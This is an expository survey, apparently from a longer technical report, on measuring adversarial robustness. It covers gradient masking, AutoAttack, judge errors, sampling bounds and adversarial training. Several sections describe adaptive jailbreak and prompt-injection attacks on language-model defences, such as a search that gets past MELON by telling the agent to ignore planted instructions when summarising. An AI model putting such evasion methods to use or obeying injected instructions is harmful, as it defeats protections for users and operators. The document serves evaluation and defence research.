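*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to resist attackers with full access to the classifier, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on gradients that mislead or stop an iterative search, and the paper developed attacks that get round each type of obstacle. Many defences had therefore passed their original tests because V − P was large, and those tests did not reveal the gap.

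Gradient masking can also defeat a generator trained by passing gradients through the target. If PGD and an AdvGAN-style generator both fail on a classifier with masked gradients, they fail for the same reason, so the generator's failure adds little evidence of robustness. Attackers trained on a judge's score don't need gradients through the target, but they can similarly lack a useful training signal on goals where every attempt fails.

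Researchers compiled a checklist of five symptoms of masking. For example, a one-step attack may beat an iterative one, or an attack with no limit on the size of the change may still fail on some images. Papers on defences began to treat the absence of these symptoms as proof that there was no masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that inject random noise into the network and found that the five symptoms do not cover every case of masking.

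### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, needs no tuning for each target. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, describe its four attacks:

- a version of PGD that uses cross-entropy;
- a version of PGD whose loss is a ratio of differences between outputs, so that multiplying every output by 100 has no effect on it;
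- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label;
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and uses no gradients.

AutoAttack's last three attacks may succeed on targets that defeat the first. AutoAttack still misses some weaknesses, and RobustBench limits its leaderboard to classifiers on which such attacks tend to work. Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers whose gradients are mostly zero, whose answers are random, or which run an optimisation loop before answering. The leaderboard also lists the lowest known robust accuracy for each entry, so the result of a stronger outside attack can replace AutoAttack's figure.

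Lorenz and colleagues tested what happens when a detector screens the images. AutoAttack succeeded on 100% of CIFAR-10 test images against an undefended classifier at the usual limit of 8/255, but a simple detector of unusual frequencies then caught all of them. DeepFool, an older attack that looks for a very small change, also succeeded on 100% without the detector, and 53% of its images got past both the classifier and the detector. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack's changes are unrealistically strong. But AutoAttack targets only the classifier and isn't designed to evade a detector, so its 0% success rate against the combined system gives no information about that system's robustness. DeepFool's result shows that the system fails on at least 53% of images when changes aren't held to the 8/255 limit.

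AutoAttack is also a shared solution, since it uses the same set of attacks against every defence. *A Multi-objective Memetic Algorithm for Auto Adversarial Attack Optimization Design* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2022) instead searches for a new sequence of attacks for each defended model. The algorithm chooses the attacks, losses, step counts and sizes, and whether each attack starts from the original image or from the previous attack's output. To save time, it first tries sequences on a small set of images whose losses range from low to high. Sun and colleagues report that earlier searches of this kind reached lower robust accuracy than fixed attacks did.

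An evaluator who wants to bound V on the test images can legitimately choose a sequence by its results on those images, because each success is a real failure of the target, however the evaluator found it. In most of machine learning, choosing by test results would be cheating.

### A solver that improved on AutoAttack

On very small networks, a complete solver can show how much a good attack misses, because given enough time it either finds an attack within a stated limit or proves that none exists. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, 2022) used one to check AutoAttack on three handwritten-digit classifiers with two to six layers of 256 units.

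For each classifier, they took the first 40 test images that it labelled correctly, giving 120 cases. AutoAttack first searched for the smallest change per pixel that would alter the label. The solver then searched for an attack within a limit 2% smaller than that change, and kept lowering the limit until it proved that no attack remained or 30 minutes had passed.

The solver found a smaller successful change in 53.3% of cases, or 64 of the 120. The average reduction was 26.3%, the median 22% and the largest 58%. (These figures must describe only the improved cases, since a median over all 120 would be close to zero.)

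These figures are sizes of change and don't convert directly into success rates. Suppose the threat model allows a change of 0.05 and AutoAttack needs 0.06 to break some image, so the image counts as robust. If the solver reduces the necessary change by 26.3%, to 0.044, the image counts as broken. An image on which AutoAttack needed only 0.03 was already broken, and one on which it needed 0.20 still counts as robust after a 58% reduction. A weaker attack therefore lowers the success rate only through images near the limit.

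The true shortfall could be larger than the solver found. For each image, the solver searched only for attacks that produced the same wrong label as AutoAttack's last success, but another label might have needed a smaller change. It may also have run out of time on some of the 56 cases where it found no improvement. Even so, the experiment is unusual in partly measuring V − P. It used networks far smaller than those in use, and there is no reason to expect the same percentages on larger ones.

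### Adaptive attacks on language-model defences

For language models, the best evidence on the size of the shortfall comes from Nasr and colleagues, who attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, using either a fixed list of known attacks or a standard search not adapted to the defence. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

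The team chose the attacker it expected to work best on each defence. One was GCG, and another was a language model trained by reinforcement learning and given the methods section of the defence's paper. This model ran 32 sessions per test item, updating its weights as it went. In each session it made five attempts and received the target's output and a score after each. The third attacker was a search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts and another model rated the results from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries per scenario. More than 500 people also took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

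None of these attackers was tested on held-out goals. Even the trained one learned on the items it attacked, so the results fall under P, the success rate for attacks fitted to each goal.

Most of the results outside agent tasks came from reinforcement learning. Its success rate on HarmBench was 98% against RPO, which adds an optimised protective prompt, and GCG reached 96%. It reached 100% on HarmBench against Circuit Breakers and also succeeded in every case against StruQ, a model trained to ignore instructions in its data. Data Sentinel inserts a secret key into a trial task and flags any text that stops the model from repeating the key. The reinforcement learning attacker got past this check and made the model perform a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

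The other defences faced prompt injections in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an AI agent reads messages and uses tools. Spotlighting marks which text the agent should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor are filters. The table compares AgentDojo's fixed attack with the adaptive search on two models. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

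| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search | Gemini 2.5 Pro: ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
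| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

MetaSecAlign, the remaining defence, is a Llama model trained against prompt injection. Its developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search reached 96%.

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack scored 0% with every defence and also with none, so it could not have detected any benefit from a defence. The search found weaknesses in all eight configurations, and its successes on GPT-5 Mini typically took only 38 to 110 queries.

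Nasr and colleagues write that prompt-based defences made the model no more robust. Their results for Gemini support this, but on GPT-5 Mini the search's success rate fell from 75% to 47% with Spotlighting. With 80 scenarios, the choice of scenarios alone can't explain a 28-point drop. Spotlighting may have made working attacks on this model rarer, or only harder to find. The search's results also varied a lot between runs, and Nasr and colleagues expect several runs per scenario to reach a high success rate on GPT-5 Mini too. PIGuard held up best among the filters, but the Gemini agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it.

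Attacks on MELON show how much an attacker can gain from knowing the defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise the material. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON attributes the call to planted text. On Llama 3.3 70B, a search given no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time. When given a full description, the search found attacks that told the agent to ignore the planted instructions if it was summarising a file, and its success rate rose to 95%. The uninformed search therefore understated the worst-case success rate by at least 19 percentage points.

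In the competition, even the adaptive search fell short of the worst case. People and the search both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded on each of them, so V is 100% on this set, while the search succeeded on 20, or 69%, which is 31 points lower. This doesn't show that a typical person attacks better than the search. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, one beat the search with 75% and the other two did worse. The human result combines attempts by hundreds of different attackers, whereas the search had one run per scenario.

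Nasr and colleagues did not test defences in which the agent commits to a plan before reading any untrusted text, because the design itself would have blocked the attacks in most of their scenarios. Such defences suit only a limited set of tasks. Nasr and colleagues also warn against using these figures to rank the 12 defences, since the benchmarks differ. They think filters may still be worth using because filters stop some unsophisticated attacks.

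### Predicting the remaining gap

Since stronger attacks are expensive, researchers have tried to predict their results from cheaper tests. The simplest approach extends the curve of success against the number of attempts. Hughes, Price and colleagues did this in the 2024 paper *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, which introduced the attack that makes random changes to a request. They fitted

−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b),

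where N is the number of attempts and a and b are constants. With a = 2 and b = 0.3, for example, the formula gives 14% at one attempt, 61% at 100 and 88% at 10,000.

For any positive a and b, the formula approaches 100% as N grows, so it can't account for goals that the attacker will never break. Early results may not show whether such goals exist. For example, every attempt might have a 0.2% chance of success in one set of 100 goals, while in a second set the chance is 0.4% for half the goals and zero for the rest. After ten attempts per goal, the expected success rate is 2.0% on both sets, so no curve fitted to those results could reliably distinguish them. After 1,000 attempts, the expected rate is 86% on the first set and 49% on the second.

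*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) predicts failures at the scale of a deployed product. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of a bad response to each prompt in a small sample, then use the highest of these probabilities to extrapolate how the maximum grows as the number of prompts rises. This is more informative than counting failures, because a prompt with a one-in-a-million chance of a bad response adds information even if no bad response appears in the test. The forecast assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the sample, which may be roughly true for ordinary users but is not true for an attacker who invents a new tactic.

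Another approach is to extrapolate from weaker attackers to stronger ones. In the 2025 paper *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov and colleagues relate attack success to the difference in general capability between attacker and target. This could help predict how often stronger attackers will succeed against a current model. But a measure of general capability doesn't account for attack training. Such training more than doubled the single-message success rate of Bullwinkel and colleagues' smaller attacker, while a curve based only on general capability would predict nearly the same rate before and after training.

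Attacks that take little compute can also help estimate how models will fare against attacks that take more. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, another 2025 paper, Beyer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 across models between the results of fast tests and those of a larger set of attacks. The fast tests therefore account for about 76% of the variation between models, which makes them useful for deciding which models to examine first.

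Correlation doesn't measure how far the low-compute attack's success rate falls short, though. If that attack succeeds on 10%, 20% and 30% of goals for three models, and a strong attack succeeds on 60%, 75% and 90%, the correlation is a perfect 1. An evaluator with only the low-compute results would put robustness at no more than 90%, 80% and 70%, when the strong attack shows it is at most 40%, 25% and 10%. The correlation can also fail to hold for a new defence, especially if its developers tuned it to stop the low-compute attack. Latent adversarial training, for example, stopped Best-of-N but not IHO.

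Extrapolation would have failed in two situations that Nasr and colleagues encountered. Their search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, so its curve would have been little help in predicting which scenarios people went on to break. Against Data Sentinel, the trained attacker's scores were uniformly low at first because the defence blocked its simple prompts. Midway through training, it found a few attacks that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that exploited details of the defence.

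An ASR of 40% means that the generator found working attacks for 40% of the goals, so robustness is at most 60%, and later findings cannot raise that limit. A forecast that a stronger attacker would reach 70% does not lower the limit, however accurate past forecasts have been, because it supplies no attacks for the other 30 points. The true V could still be 45% or 95%. The forecast does give the evaluator a reason to keep searching, and each new goal for which the search finds a working attack tightens the bound.

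## What makes a success rate a valid lower bound on failure

An attack success rate of 40% limits robustness to at most 60% only if four conditions hold: every successful attack obeyed the threat model, the judge was right about the successes, the evaluators state how many attempts the attacker had, and the claim allows for sampling error. A weak attacker makes the bound loose but still valid. If any of the four conditions fails, the reported success rate can exceed the true failure rate, which makes the bound false.

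### Staying within the threat model

An evaluator can check an image attack by subtracting the original image from the altered one and comparing the largest change with the limit. Rules for attacks on language models are harder to check because they describe what a realistic attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues sometimes require GPT-Red's text to match the usual format of the tool response it replaces, or to stay under a length limit. They enforce the rules partly with ordinary code and partly with language models. These models make mistakes, and each invalid attack they let through can add a false success.

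In their jailbreak training, Wallace and colleagues also reject prompts that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation. The answer to such a prompt gives the user nothing new.

If evaluators report 40 successes in 100 goals and later find that five of the successful attacks broke the rules, the bound falls from 40% to 35%. The target may still be vulnerable on those five goals, but the test no longer shows it.

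An attack that succeeds under strict rules also counts as a success under looser ones, so a failure rate measured under the strict rules is a lower bound for the looser ones. For example, an attack that changes each pixel by at most 4/255 is also allowed at a limit of 8/255. The reverse does not hold, so the successes of Generation Exploitation, which tries 49 combinations of sampling settings on the target, give no bound for a service that fixes those settings.

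The system tested also has to be the system the claim is about. Wallace and colleagues ran one of their evaluations on models without the protections used in OpenAI's products, and they note that real attackers would succeed less often. The resulting rates are a lower bound on how often the bare models fail, not on how often the products do.

Finally, complying with each goal must actually be a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 supposedly harmful requests they had sent to Llama 2 and found that complying with many of them would not violate the providers' policies under any reasonable reading. One request was for tips on using adult dating apps. They also compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's policy at the time. Complying with one would clearly violate the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Several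 were only questions about whether the model can do something, such as generate campaign materials for different demographic groups. Llama 3 responded to that one with a request for more information, and it refused the one clear violation. The study that introduced these requests had reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Which worst case each rate bounds

Generation Exploitation's 89% success rate used 392 responses per goal and GCG's 31% used one, so the two are not comparable. Each is still a valid lower bound on some worst-case failure rate, provided the judge was right and the threat model allows both methods. If one attempt succeeds on a goal, an attacker allowed 392 attempts also succeeds, so GCG's 31% is also a lower bound for the larger budget. Generation Exploitation's 89% has to be divided by 392 to give a lower bound for a single attempt.

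| Worst-case failure rate | Lower bound from Generation Exploitation | Lower bound from GCG |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, V_1 | 0.23% | 31% |
| 392 attempts, V_392 | 89% | 31% |

GCG gives a much tighter bound for one attempt, and Generation Exploitation does for 392 attempts. These figures don't settle whether Generation Exploitation is the more effective attack, as the original study concluded. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would try 392 of the suffixes GCG produces during its search and count a goal as broken if any of them works. GCG's single attempt also comes after 500 search steps on the target, so evaluators should report search queries separately from scored attempts.

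Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether the sampling settings themselves weaken the model. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of the 49 settings, on two sizes of Llama 2. A single response succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all the settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as sampling became more random. More random sampling had lowered the success probability of many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others. If a request's success probability rises from 0% to 5% per response, its chance of at least one success in 49 responses rises from 0% to 92%.

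The paper's own baseline, an 83% success rate from resampling each unmodified request 50 times, is at best a lower bound on V_50 for an attacker who can set the temperature, which controls randomness, as high as 2.0. The 83% also includes requests that were never harmful. The experiment still shows that any attack scored over many attempts should have to beat plain repetition.

A single paper can use "attack success rate" in more than one sense. In one chart, Wallace and colleagues count a test case as broken if any attempt succeeds, and in another they average over attempts. The first rate is a lower bound on the failure rate for the full number of attempts, and the second is a lower bound on V_1.

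### Judge errors

Let α be the true success rate with one attempt per goal. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attempts that it mistakes for successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

E[ASR] = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

The two terms are the real successes that the judge catches and the failures that it gets wrong. Solving for α gives

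α = (E[ASR] − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In their example, two systems each fail on 50% of goals, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the expected scores are 60% and 46%. These figures imply that the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first system, and a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the second. The formula gives the true failure rate for both, since (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) and (0.46 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16) both equal 0.5. Without the correction, the 60% score is not a valid lower bound because it exceeds the true rate. The 46% score is valid only because the judge's false negatives outnumber its false positives on that system.

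Evaluators often know the FPR better than the TPR, because a collection of harmless responses is enough to measure it. They can then assume that the judge misses nothing, which gives the smallest α consistent with the result:

α ≥ (E[ASR] − FPR) / (1 − FPR).

For the system that scored 60%, this gives 0.30/0.70, or 43%. The bound is looser than it needs to be, but it is true.

Judges' error rates differ between target models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose judges often mistook one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 for harmful output, but rarely made such errors on other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%. A false positive rate measured on one model may therefore be wrong for another.

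### How errors build up over attempts

When one success in k attempts breaks a goal, the judge has k chances to make a mistake. Suppose the target is perfectly robust and the judge's errors are independent. The expected success rate is then

1 − (1 − FPR)^k.

| False-positive rate | 1 attempt | 50 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 39% | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 40% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 5% |

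The comparison of IHO with earlier attacks uses a budget of 512 attempts per goal. At that budget, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in a hundred as harmful makes a perfectly robust model look almost completely broken. Limbach and colleagues make the same argument about large budgets. Keeping false successes to 5% of goals requires a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,000. To confirm a rate that low with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need roughly 30,000 harmless responses on which the judge made no mistakes.

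A judge's errors are not independent across attempts, which can reduce how much they inflate the success rate. If the judge wrongly marks every response to 1% of the goals as a success and is always right on the rest, the share of goals falsely counted as successes stays at 1% however many attempts the attacker makes. Most judges probably fall between this case and full independence, so an evaluator can't work out the inflation from the false positive rate alone.

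Generation Exploitation limits the problem by using a separate scoring model to pick the most promising of the 392 responses and showing the judge only that one, so the judge can make at most one error per goal. But the scoring model and the judge had the same kind of training, on different data from the same source, so the scoring model may tend to pick responses that the judge will misclassify.

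### Attackers that learn from the judge

Training an attacker on a judge's scores can raise the judge's false-positive rate (FPR), because the attacker gets the same reward for a mistaken success as for a real one. Suppose one tactic gets harmful answers on 10% of attempts, and another gets harmless answers that the judge mistakes for harmful on 15%. Training will favour the second tactic. The FPR is an average over the responses that a particular attacker produces, so a rate measured on ordinary responses, or before training, may be far too low for the trained attacker.

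When choosing a judge for IHO, Limbach and colleagues had to consider whether it would count empty or nonsensical responses as successes. One candidate, Aegis, counted empty responses as successes, and two versions of Llama Guard gave high harm scores to toxic gibberish. The Circuit Breakers defence produces such gibberish, so an attacker trained with one of those judges could have been rewarded for triggering the defence. StrongREJECT scores such text close to zero.

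Early in IHO's training, many prompts got incoherent answers, but by the sixth cycle these had largely disappeared and the high scores went to fluent answers. This rules out the possibility that IHO was exploiting the judge simply by eliciting incoherent answers. A fluent answer can still be harmless, though, and IHO's smaller gain under the HarmBench judge suggests that part of its advantage was specific to StrongREJECT.

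Even an untrained attacker can benefit from judge errors by making many attempts. Best-of-N may try a request up to 10,000 times, and any attempt the judge wrongly marks as successful counts towards its score.

Grading errors matter most when real successes are rare. If 1% of attacks succeed, and the grader detects 90% of those but also marks 1% of failed attacks as successes, fewer than half of the reported successes are real. Wallace and colleagues say that all their robustness evaluations of GPT-5.6 contain label noise, ambiguous cases or reward errors, which sometimes keep any model from a perfect score. When they replayed human-written attacks against the model, the grader reported one success, which human inspection showed to be a mistake.

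### What people found when they checked

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses that StrongREJECT had scored as harmful. The responses came from four open models under five attacks, including GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N, on 100 HarmBench goals. The labellers rated 1,437 (22%) of the responses harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) StrongREJECT's cutoff was 0.5, lower than the 0.8 that Limbach and colleagues later adopted to reduce such errors.

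They then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful. Accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing, and moving the cutoffs didn't fix this. This is the "coin flip" of the title, but the cases were hard because the test left out all the plain refusals that StrongREJECT had already rejected, which most judges would handle correctly. The result shows that the other judges are poor at telling StrongREJECT's real successes from its false ones, but it doesn't measure their accuracy on all the responses in an attack evaluation.

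Using several judges did not fix the errors either. On some goals, nearly all the judges agreed and were still wrong. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on responses that every other judge misclassified. Schwinn and colleagues therefore offer a smaller benchmark of 41 goals on which judges are more accurate, averaging 70%. A success rate on those goals bounds the failure rate for those goals only, and they may be easier to judge because the harm is obvious.

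Correcting for the judge's errors can change which attack looks strongest. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest after. Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real. This understates the rate for an attack with many reported successes per goal. If precision is 22% and a goal has ten reported successes with independent errors, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.78^10, or 92%, not 22%. So the reversal may be partly an artifact of the correction method.

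Limbach and colleagues take the number of reported successes into account. Their corrected rate is

(1/B) · Σ_z [ 1 − (1 − p̂)^(K_z) ],

where B is the number of goals, K_z is the number of reported successes on goal z, and p̂ is the estimated precision. With a precision of 50%, a goal with one reported success contributes 0.5 and a goal with five contributes 0.97.

To estimate p̂, one author labelled up to 100 reported successes for each attack. The annotator saw the goal and the response but didn't know which attack or target had produced the response. This guards against favouring IHO, but with only one annotator there is no way to measure how often another person would have agreed.

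The formula also assumes that errors are independent and that precision is the same on every goal. Suppose two goals have five reported successes each, and all five are real on one goal and false on the other. The average precision is 50%, so the formula gives 97%, but the attack succeeded on only one of the two goals. Limbach and colleagues say that the corrected rate is not a guaranteed lower bound, because either assumption can fail. They also point out that the formula gives a slightly low result on average, because p̂ is itself an estimate.

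The correction formula wasn't needed for Inpainting, the untrained baseline that IHO starts from, against Circuit Breakers, because the annotator labelled all 65 reported successes. The success rate was 36.7% according to the StrongREJECT judge and 11.7% according to the human labels (22 and 7 of the 60 training goals). The judge had therefore overestimated Inpainting's rate by 213%, the largest overestimate in the study. Correction by the formula also lowered IHO's rates, most of all on Circuit Breakers, but IHO kept a clear lead over Inpainting.

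A goal counts toward the lower bound if at least one attack on it really succeeded. An evaluator can read the successes the judge reported for each goal, starting with the highest scores, and stop at the first harmful response. The share of goals with a confirmed success then depends on the evaluator's judgement, but not on the judge's precision or on whether its errors are independent. Harmful responses that the judge missed can make the bound looser, but it remains valid.

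### Disagreement about what counts as harm

Human labels can show whether an attack succeeded only if everyone agrees on what counts as harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Five papers wrote their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the model that judged the responses.

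They then applied eight evaluators from these papers to the same 1,040 responses, which came from two Llama models that each answered 520 AdvBench requests under the GCG attack. The first author labelled every response and found 48 successes. The table gives the errors of four evaluators against those labels.

| Evaluator | Successes missed, of 48 | False successes, of 992 |
|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 7 | 27 |
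| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 |

OpenAI Moderation reported 58 successes, close to the true 48, but only 13 of them were right. A judge's total can therefore be nearly correct even when most of the successes it reports are wrong. The HarmBench classifier missed 21 successes but wrongly reported only six, so it is the safest of these four for a lower bound. Even its false-positive rate of 0.6% would be too high for 512 attempts, because if the errors were independent, it would report at least one success against a perfectly robust target about 95% of the time.

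By the human labels, GCG succeeded on 4.2% of requests with Llama 2 and 5.0% with Llama 3, a difference well within chance. The HarmBench classifier made Llama 2 look more vulnerable, at 4.4% against 1.9% for Llama 3, although this difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests. It missed 14 of Llama 3's answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation made Llama 3 look more vulnerable, at 7.7% against 3.5% for Llama 2. It flagged 34 harmless Llama 3 responses, nearly all of them refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and weapons.

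Some disagreements between judges come from different definitions of success, not from mistakes. Success can mean that the model complied with the request or that its answer could cause harm. When Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear, two classifiers flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier treated it as parody. The annotator's rule also varied by topic, counting instructions for weapons or hacking even if they wouldn't work, but fake news only if it was plausible enough to do harm.

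The success rate also depends on the cutoff on the judge's scale. One judge that rated responses from 1 to 5 gave a success rate of 4.6% with a cutoff of 3, and 1.3% when only a 5 counted. Limbach and colleagues give an invented example with a cutoff of 0.5, where four responses that each score 0.49 count as no success, while one response at 0.51 and three at zero count as a full success. Their alternative measure averages over every cutoff and every number of attempts up to a maximum. It reflects how severe the harm is, but it doesn't bound the worst-case failure rate because it combines many definitions of success.

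Large differences between attacks are still detectable despite these problems. Wan and colleagues also tested an attack that removes the model's ability to refuse by altering its internal computation. It scored 58 to 91 points higher than GCG under all eight evaluators. A judge with an error rate of a few percent is accurate enough to establish a gap that large, but not to distinguish 4% from 5%.

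### Sampling error

Suppose the judge is always right and an attacker breaks 30 of 100 goals with one attempt each. If the target always gives the same answer to the same prompt, at least 30% of those 100 goals are breakable, and no statistics are needed to show it. But evaluators usually want to generalize to a wider population of goals, and the 100 may happen to be easier than average.

The exact way to allow for this is the Clopper–Pearson bound. It looks for the true rate L at which 30 or more successes in 100 would happen only 5% of the time:

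Σ from i = 30 to 100 of C(100, i) · L^i · (1 − L)^(100 − i) = 0.05,

where C(100, i) is the number of ways to choose i goals out of 100. The solution is L ≈ 22.5%. If the true rate were any lower, a result this high would be less likely still. The evaluator can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at least 22.5% and robustness is at most 77.5%. The same 30% measured on 40 goals gives a bound of only 18%, and on 1,000 goals it gives 27.6%.

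IHO succeeded on 29 of 40 held-out goals against Circuit Breakers, a rate of 72% with a lower bound of about 59%. Even that lower bound is far above anything the earlier attacks achieved on this target, so sampling error would not overturn the finding that the defence fails often, but judge error could.

An evaluator can combine the allowances for sampling and judge error. Suppose 30 of 100 single attempts count as successes and the judge's FPR is 5%. The evaluator first lowers the measured rate from 30% to 22.5% to allow for sampling, then corrects for false positives, which gives (0.225 − 0.05)/0.95, or 18%. This raises the upper limit on robustness from an apparent 70% to 82%. If the FPR is an estimate, the evaluator should use the highest value consistent with the data.

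The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that the goals are independent random draws from the population, but few benchmarks are built that way. Authors write goals by hand, and several may be variants of one request that succeed or fail together, so 100 goals can be only as informative as a much smaller independent sample. Chouldechova and colleagues add that comparisons between risk categories are unreliable because nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests across categories. A higher success rate for adult content than for crime may only mean that the adult-content requests were easier.

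### Choosing the best attacker on the test goals

Evaluators often run several attackers, or several saved versions of one, and report the highest score. If the target always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the bound on V still holds. But the highest score overstates how well the chosen attacker will perform on new goals, because it is partly due to luck. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore distinguish the best attack's success rate on the goals used to choose it from its rate on new goals. They give the headline figure in the GPTFuzzer paper, which introduced a method for generating jailbreak templates, as an example of the first rate.

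Reporting only the best attacker's score can make the lower bound invalid when the target's answers vary randomly. Suppose the target has a 30% chance of failing on each attempt at any goal, so that V_1 is 30%, and 20 equally good attackers each make one attempt at 100 goals. The best of them will typically score about 39%. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound for 39 successes is 30.8%, which is above the true rate, although this is supposed to happen only one time in 20. The bound fails here because the evaluators made 20 attempts at each goal and reported the luckiest set as if it were the only one.

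Evaluators can correct this in three ways. They can pool all the attempts and report a bound on V_20. They can divide the permitted error of 5% by the number of attackers, which lowers the bound for 39 successes to about 26%. Or they can choose the attacker on one set of goals and then run it once on another, where the ordinary calculation applies. Goals that they use to pick a generator's final version, its number of training cycles or its judge's cutoff no longer count as held out.

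## Success rates on models trained against the same attacker

Adversarial training uses attacks as training data for the target. The attacker finds inputs on which the target fails, the developer trains the target to handle them correctly, and the attacker tries again. The attacker's success rate usually falls afterwards. This may be because the target has become harder for anyone to break, or only because it has learned to resist the kind of attack this attacker produces.

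### What the training loop minimises

For an image classifier f with weights θ, the aim of adversarial training is

min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The inner part is the loss under the most damaging allowed change δ to the image x, and training looks for weights that keep this loss low. Nobody can find the most damaging change exactly for a large network, so the developer substitutes the change δ_A(x) found by some attacker A:

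min over θ of E[ L(f_θ(x + δ_A(x)), y) ].

For any given weights, the average loss under A's changes can't exceed the average worst-case loss, because A's change is one of the allowed changes. Training against A therefore reduces a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The worst-case loss may fall too, or the gap between it and the bound may widen.

Suppose that before the target is trained against attacker A, A succeeds on 60 of 100 goals and some allowed attack would work for 80. After training, A succeeds on 5. Working attacks might remain for only 15 goals if the target has become more robust in general, or for 78 if it has learned to resist only attacks like A's. The evaluator sees five successes either way and can claim only that robustness is at most 95%. The 60 earlier successes don't count towards this bound because training changed the target's weights, so the evaluator has to run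 those attacks again.

A second attacker, B, not used in training, can help distinguish the two cases. If B broke 50 goals before training and 10 afterwards, much of the improvement extends beyond A. If B still breaks 48, the target has mostly learned to resist A, and the upper limit on robustness drops from 95% to 52% or lower. A low rate for B is harder to interpret, since A and B may miss the same attacks.

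The two rates can be very far apart, as the 2% and 96% measured for MetaSecAlign show.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training of image classifiers takes a lot of computation because each image needs a new attack every time it comes up in training. Training on FGSM alone would save most of that computation, since FGSM needs only a tenth of the passes of ten-step PGD, but it can fail completely to make the classifier robust. Classifiers trained this way at a limit of 8/255 have kept 84.89% accuracy on unaltered images but had 0.00% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

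Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, show a similar collapse during training. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with one-step attacks at 8/255 and tested it with 50-step PGD. Partway through training, its accuracy under PGD fell abruptly. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, a classifier still resists one-step attacks but no longer resists attacks with several steps. An evaluator who tested such a classifier only with FGSM, a one-step attack, would conclude that the training had worked.

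FGSM tries a single point for each image, so training lowers the loss at that point but not necessarily in the rest of the allowed region. Because FGSM takes its direction from the classifier's gradient, each update to the classifier also changes the next attack. Training can therefore reduce the loss by changing the gradient so that FGSM steps in a harmless direction. PGD takes many small steps and can still find the damaging changes.

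PGD does far better than FGSM on these classifiers, as it would on one without gradient masking. So they don't show a familiar warning sign of masking, a one-step attack that beats an iterative one. The evaluator has to run PGD and check how large the difference is.

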